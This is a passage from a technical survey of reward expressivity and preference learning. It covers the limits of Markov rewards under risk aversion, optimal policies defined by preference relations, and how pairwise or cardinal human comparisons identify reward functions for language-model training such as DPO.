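Risk aversion causes a different problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who prefers a sure return of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists represent this attitude by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the return, which gives the sure option a score of 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But no Markov reward can produce a return equal to the square root of another reward's return. The first unit of reward would add 1 and the second only 0.41, so the reward for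 the same step would depend on how much the agent had already collected.

By the general theorem, if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable histories in the same order, the return of one is a positive multiple of the other's, plus a constant. As in the keeper's case, the order of the histories determines the relative sizes of the differences between their returns. A designer who uses rewards to describe how a good day trades off against a bad one therefore also determines which gambles the agent accepts.

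Skalse and Abate leave open whether this particular limit on the discount factor is necessary, but some limit is. With $\gamma = 0.1$, suppose one reward function has the levels 0, 1 and 2 and another has 0, 1 and 3. All later rewards together can add at most 0.33 to the return, so the first step at which two histories differ in reward determines which has the higher return. Both reward functions therefore rank every history in the same order, despite the different spacing of their levels. Without chance, the order of the reward levels is enough to determine how an agent that discounts this steeply ranks histories.

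Some environments are also exceptions. In a tree, where each state has only one possible past, the state determines everything the agent has collected, so a reward function can reproduce any transformation of the return. In other environments, the agent may need extra memory. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose its score is the average total minus $k$ times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. The second plan is better if $k$ is above 2, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward.

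Skalse and Abate also discuss tasks that depend on what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, a designer can list the states that allow a return and write an ordinary reward function. But no single reward function expresses such a task in every environment. The same applies to an instruction to stay out of doomed states, because which states are doomed depends on how the system moves.

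### Optimal policies without a reward function

An agent may not need a reward function. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) defines a Direct Preference Process as an environment with a finite number of steps, together with a ranking of probability distributions over complete histories. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can occur, it leads to a distribution ranked at least as high as any other policy's.

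An optimal policy provably exists if the ranking is complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency means that if $A$ is at least as good as $B$, mixing each with the same $C$ in the same proportion leaves the first mixture at least as good as the second. Mixing can turn a strict preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Independence is a stronger condition because it also rules out the tie.

The proof works backwards from the last step, where the agent picks an action that leads to the best available distribution. One step earlier, each action leads to a mixture of last-step situations. By consistency, the best continuation in each situation also gives the best mixture, so the agent can again compare its actions one at a time. The same procedure finds the best policy for a reward function, but here it uses only comparisons.

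One of their examples is a goal with an unacceptable risk. Let $P(E)$ be the probability of some unacceptable event, such as death, and let $u$ give the utility of each history. A distribution's score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \text{expected value of } u & \text{if } P(E) = 0,\\ \beta e^{P(E)} & \text{if } P(E) > 0. \end{cases}$$

The paper requires only that $\beta$ be lower than every value of $u$, but $\beta$ must also be negative for the score to fall as the risk rises. With $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a 90% risk of death would score 1.23 and beat a safe snack worth 1. With $\beta = -1$ and a feast worth 3, the scores are these:

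| Option | Risk of death | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feast | 0% | 3 |
| Snack | 0% | 1 |
| Feast if the animal survives | 10% | −1.11 |
| Snack if the animal survives | 10% | −1.11 |
| Feast if the animal survives | 90% | −2.46 |

The feast is better than the snack, but adding a 10% risk of death to both makes them tie. This ranking violates independence and continuity, though not consistency, so no reward function expresses it. An optimal policy still exists. If the animal can't avoid the 10% risk, the two meals tie beforehand, and the optimal policy chooses the feast once the animal has survived. Lexical priority violates only continuity, so it also guarantees an optimal policy.

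The theorem applies even to goals stated without numbers. A designer can rank final states in any complete and transitive order, then judge each distribution by the worst state it might produce. This rule is consistent because mixing two distributions with the same third one can make their worst states equal but can't reverse their order. A ranking of states by distance from failure is therefore enough to define an optimal policy, if the designer accepts this way of judging risk. The drawback, as with an infinite penalty, is that the rule treats large and small risks of death as equally bad.

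Completeness and transitivity alone don't guarantee that preferences can be written as a reward function. In a simplified version of the paper's counterexample, an agent acts twice, each time either pressing a button or holding still, and sees the result of a fair coin toss after each action. If it is certain that the agent held still first and then saw heads, a distribution's score is the expected number of presses. Otherwise its score is minus that number. At the start nothing makes heads certain, so the best plan is never to press. After the agent has held still and seen heads, pressing scores 1 and holding still scores 0, so no policy is best from both points.

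The median has the same defect, as Weng's example showed. Both the median and the worst case use only the order of outcomes, but only the worst case guarantees a policy that remains best throughout.

Colaço Carr and colleagues allow policies to depend on the whole history. An agent that remembers less can be optimal only if, whenever it can't tell several possible histories apart, at least one action is best after every one of them.

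Planning with comparisons alone goes back to the ordinal dynamic programs of the 1970s. According to Colaço Carr and colleagues, L. G. Mitten looked in 1974 for conditions on an order that guarantee an optimal policy, but started with a separate ranking of partly completed policies at each state. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead start with a single ranking of distributions over histories, and they drop the assumption that the next state depends only on the present one. Matthew Sobel's *Ordinal dynamic programming* appeared in 1975. One of Pitis's conditions, based on Sobel's work, is that an agent's ranking of plans just before an action must match its ranking just afterwards.

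### Rewards as a language, and the memory that preferences need

If comparisons can be enough, the main reason to use reward functions is convenience. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to words, and the ranking of behaviour they produce to the words' meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they produce the same ranking.

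On this view, a good language for goals should make them easy to combine. In one example, a rat can collect a large piece of cheese and a small blue piece by one route, or the same large piece and a small pink piece by another. If the rat averages the two routes, it goes straight to the large piece and misses both small ones, so it has to combine the goals before planning a route.

Abel and Ho also restate the 2021 result too strongly. The original theorem proves only that some environments have a set of acceptable policies that no reward function can express, but they write as if every finite environment had one. An environment with one state and two actions is a counterexample, because a reward function can favour either action or make them tie, which covers every possible set.

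When preferences depend on the past, the remedy so far has been to add something to the state, such as thirst or the rewards already collected. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) derives what to add from the preferences, for problems with a finite number of steps. The method treats two histories as the same if they end in the same physical state, each plan for the future is as good after one as after the other, and this remains true after any further step they share. Under Haskell's conditions, the result is the smallest memory that lets an agent evaluate plans one step at a time.

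Suppose an animal either eats or goes hungry each day, and the only part of its past that affects its preferences is whether it ate yesterday. After 30 days there are about a billion possible histories, but the animal needs to remember only whether it ate the day before.

Haskell's approach belongs to a line of work that runs from Koopmans, who studied sequences without chance, to David Kreps and Evan Porteus, who added lotteries in 1978. It doesn't require utility to be a sum of rewards. One function combines the present with the future, and another combines the possible futures into a single value, which need not be their average. Attitudes to delay and risk can therefore vary independently, whereas with discounted rewards the same numbers determine both.

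## What comparisons reveal about a reward function

Designers often can't write down a reward function for what people want, but people can usually say which of two results they prefer. Researchers therefore fit reward functions to these judgments. Developers of language models, for example, ask people to compare two responses to the same prompt. Because the judgments are ordinal and the rewards are cardinal, the sizes of the differences between rewards have to come from something other than the judgments.

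### Perfect judges and fallible ones

Suppose a cleaning robot can clean a room in three ways. Run A is thorough, run B is adequate, and run C scratches the floor. A judge who never makes mistakes always prefers A to B and B to C. Any rewards that rank A above B and B above C fit these answers, and asking again doesn't narrow them down.

A judge who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ as

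$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\left(r(a) - r(b)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

Equal rewards give a preference rate of 50%. A reward difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. A preference rate of 73% therefore implies a reward difference of about 1.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of all possible stretches of history, including the empty one, determine the reward for every step that can occur. If the judge compares only complete histories from the start, potential-based shaping can go undetected, because it adds the same amount to every history.

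These results depend heavily on the form of the errors. If a judge picks the worse option 10% of the time no matter how large the difference between the options is, the better option's preference rate is 90% in every comparison, and we can again infer only the order from the rates.

### The link between errors and differences

The function that turns reward differences into preference rates is called the link. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic function $\sigma$. A linear link instead raises the preference rate in proportion to the difference until it reaches 100%. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 95% of the time:

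| | Logistic link | Linear link, first difference set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A's reward minus B's | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B's reward minus C's | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Predicted rate of preferring A to C | 98% | 100% |

The robot can clean adequately for certain, or try a method that gives run A with probability 70% and run C with 30%. Under the logistic link, the expected gain from trying the method is $0.7 \times 1.0 = 0.7$ and the expected loss is $0.3 \times 2.9 = 0.87$, so the robot should choose the certain option. Under the linear link, the expected loss is only 0.6, so it should try the method.

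Comparing A with C directly could show which link is wrong, but it might take many comparisons. Even if the logistic link is correct, there is a 38% chance that nobody prefers C in 50 comparisons.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that nobody has to choose a link in advance. The method assumes only that preference rates are the same increasing function of reward differences for every prompt. If people prefer A to B as often as they prefer B to C, the two reward differences are equal under any strictly increasing link. This resembles Alt's approach, except that it identifies equal steps from preference rates instead of comparing the steps directly.

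If a single link applies throughout, and there are at least three possible responses and a sufficiently rich set of comparisons, the data determine the rewards except for a common unit and a separate constant for each prompt. Neither the unit nor the constants affect which policy is best if the designer limits how far the trained model may move from the original. The cardinal information therefore depends on the assumption of a single link, but not on which link it is.

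Kallus tested this in a simulation with ten possible actions and 1,000 comparisons per run. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a policy on comparisons and assumes a logistic link, did well when the true link was logistic, but its results worsened as the true link moved away from that form. One of Kallus's methods earned the highest average reward under every link tested. It estimates the link while searching for a policy. Each candidate policy implies a set of reward differences, and the method looks for the policy whose differences best predict people's choices.

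The sizes of the differences in value between actions determine how often a policy with an entropy bonus takes each action, but they don't affect a policy that only picks the best action in each state. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, learn an entropy-regularized policy from comparisons of two actions in the same state. Their proof that it is the best such policy assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

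### Learning only which policy is better

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating differences. Their algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, and a judge compares histories from the old and new policies. The algorithm then moves the parameters in that direction if the new policy wins a majority of the comparisons, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The link can be unknown, as long as it is smooth, increasing and symmetric.

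They tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with one comparison per update. Simulated judges used either a logistic or a linear link. ZPG, an earlier algorithm by Zhang and Ying, assumes a logistic link and estimates the size of each difference. The average returns of the final policies were:

| Robot and true link | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, logistic | 1,734 | 1,589 |
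| HalfCheetah, linear | 1,346 | 1,542 |
| Hopper, logistic | 3,079 | 3,055 |
| Hopper, linear | 2,831 | 3,006 |

Sign-SZPO lost little when the link changed, while ZPG lost more than 200 points on each robot.

However, the policy that wins more comparisons isn't always the one with the higher expected return. Zhang and Ying give an example in which one policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise has a 20% chance of earning 5 and an 80% chance of earning 0. Its expected return is $1 + \varepsilon$, so it is better for any positive $\varepsilon$. But a judge who never makes mistakes prefers its history with probability only $0.2 + 0.8\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the better policy wins just 36% of comparisons, so a majority vote moves the algorithm toward the worse one.

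Zhang and Ying solve this by having the judge compare the average returns of batches of histories. With four histories per batch, the better policy in this example wins 57% of the time, counting ties as half. But the judge can only average returns whose sizes are already meaningful, so the judge must have cardinal information even though the algorithm receives only a single yes-or-no answer. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not average large batches accurately.

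### Histories and lotteries

Comparisons can also reveal the sizes of rewards when the judge makes no errors, as the keeper's feeding plans did. Suppose a robot can earn one large reward and then nothing, or a small reward on each of several successive steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, two small rewards are worth 1.9 times one small reward, and three are worth 2.71 times one. If a judge prefers the large reward to two small ones but prefers three small ones to the large reward, the large reward is between 1.9 and 2.71 times the small one. Further comparisons can narrow the range.

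Skalse and colleagues show that how much comparisons reveal about a reward function depends on the MDP. In some MDPs, error-free comparisons of stretches of history determine all the relevant rewards except for their unit. In others, they reveal only the order of the rewards and which ones are positive, zero or negative. Comparisons between lotteries over histories determine the reward function except for its unit and potential-based shaping. If the environment involves chance, error-free comparisons of known histories may not be enough to find the best policy.

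### Two people with the same answers

A language model is also a policy, with prompts as states and responses as actions. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always find the best available model from comparisons of responses to the same prompt.

Suppose there are two prompts, a question about the dose of a medicine and a request for a cover letter. Two policies are available. Policy M gives the correct dose and a clumsy letter, while policy L gives a wrong dose and a polished letter. Ana and Ben both prefer the correct dose and the polished letter, but they value these improvements differently:

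| | Correct dose instead of wrong dose | Polished letter instead of clumsy letter | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 1 | M |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | L |

Ana and Ben give identical answers to both prompts, so an algorithm that sees only these answers must choose the same policy for both people. That policy is wrong for Ben if it is M and wrong for Ana if it is L. Collecting more answers doesn't help, and tossing a coin would pick the wrong policy for each of them half the time.

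The conflict would disappear if a third policy did well on both prompts, but training doesn't always produce one. Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with DPO and tracked its loss, which measures how poorly it fits people's choices, on 100 test examples. The average loss fell, but the loss rose on 27% of the examples.

The proof assumes that the data show only which response is better. If Ana and Ben made errors according to the Bradley-Terry model, their preference rates would differ. Ana would choose the correct dose almost always and the polished letter 73% of the time, while Ben would choose the correct dose 73% of the time and the polished letter 88% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Kallus's result, which uses preference rates.

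Whitfill and Slocum reply that preference rates don't reliably indicate how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate health information to dangerous advice, but the second improvement matters far more. If they are right, the assumption of a common link fails too. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to estimate that pair's preference rate.

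The proof also excludes comparisons across prompts. If Ana said whether she would rather correct the dose or polish the letter, her answer would be enough to choose between M and L, and it would still be ordinal. With many prompts, a ranking of improvements may not settle whether one large improvement outweighs several small ones. People would then have to compare combinations of improvements or say how large each one is.

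### Asking how much people would pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked five hired labellers how much better one response was than another. The labellers made more than 25,000 judgments about pairs of responses from two public datasets. For each pair, they chose the better response and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. For some judgments, they measured the improvement against a reference improvement, set to 1, instead of in money. The labellers reported that judging size took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison.

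The researchers then trained models with a cardinal version of DPO, which fits differences in reward to the stated amounts. On new examples, it predicted these amounts with 56% less squared error than ordinary DPO. The amounts therefore contain a pattern that a model can learn, though they may not measure importance correctly.

A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to judge each model as a whole. The cardinal method favoured the model the labeller preferred, or one of two tied models, in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. However, the researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the cardinal method's advantage.

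They also trained a language model with 7 billion parameters. When an existing reward model supplied exact differences in place of human judgments, the cardinal method achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO. With the human judgments, the results were mixed:

| Share of test pairs in which the method ranked the preferred response higher | DPO | Cardinal method |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs counted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
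| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The cardinal method did better where people had stated larger amounts and worse on style, which fits its purpose. But both methods were close to chance overall, and Whitfill and Slocum report no significance tests for these figures.

Earlier researchers avoided cardinal judgments because they expected them to be noisy, inconsistent between people and tiring to make. On a small set of shared examples, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time. They also only stated what they would pay, and never had to pay it. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real payments, though that research wasn't about chatbot responses.

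Another problem with measuring value in money is that it assumes each extra dollar is worth the same to a labeller, whatever the total. A rich labeller may also offer more than a poor one for an improvement that matters less. Dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation removes this difference in scale, but it also removes any real difference in how much the labellers care. A healthy labeller might also pay little for a correct answer about a medicine that other people's lives depend on.

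### Ratings from one to nine

Another approach keeps ordinary comparisons but changes the reward model. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a language model assigns each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The predicted chance that people prefer one response to another is the chance that a rating drawn from the first response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's. Training raises this probability for the response that people chose, and so far it uses only the order of the ratings.

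The final reward, however, is the average rating, which treats the steps between ratings as equal. This average can disagree with the comparison the model was trained on. Suppose one response has a 60% chance of a rating of 6 and a 40% chance of a rating of 1, while another is certain to get a 5. The first wins the comparison 60% of the time, but its average is 4, so the second gets the higher reward.

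On four benchmarks, a version with 32 billion parameters had an average score of 74.2%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best of the earlier models tested. Training the same model with the Bradley-Terry objective instead lowered the results by 1.1% to 2.1%. Using the most probable rating instead of the average lowered them by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because many responses then tied. The average therefore helps separate responses, but the benchmarks only test whether a model picks the better response, so they can't show whether the step from 4 to 6 is worth as much as the step from 6 to 8.

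Comparisons also can't show whether a response is good enough, since one of two bad responses can still be better than the other. The researchers therefore labelled some of the training data as bad, normal or good. Training then moved the ratings of bad responses towards 1 to 3, normal ones towards 4 to 6 and good ones towards 7 to 9. On one benchmark, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. A designer can use these labels to set a threshold for failure, such as any rating below 4. However, the labels don't determine how much worse a bad response is than a normal one.
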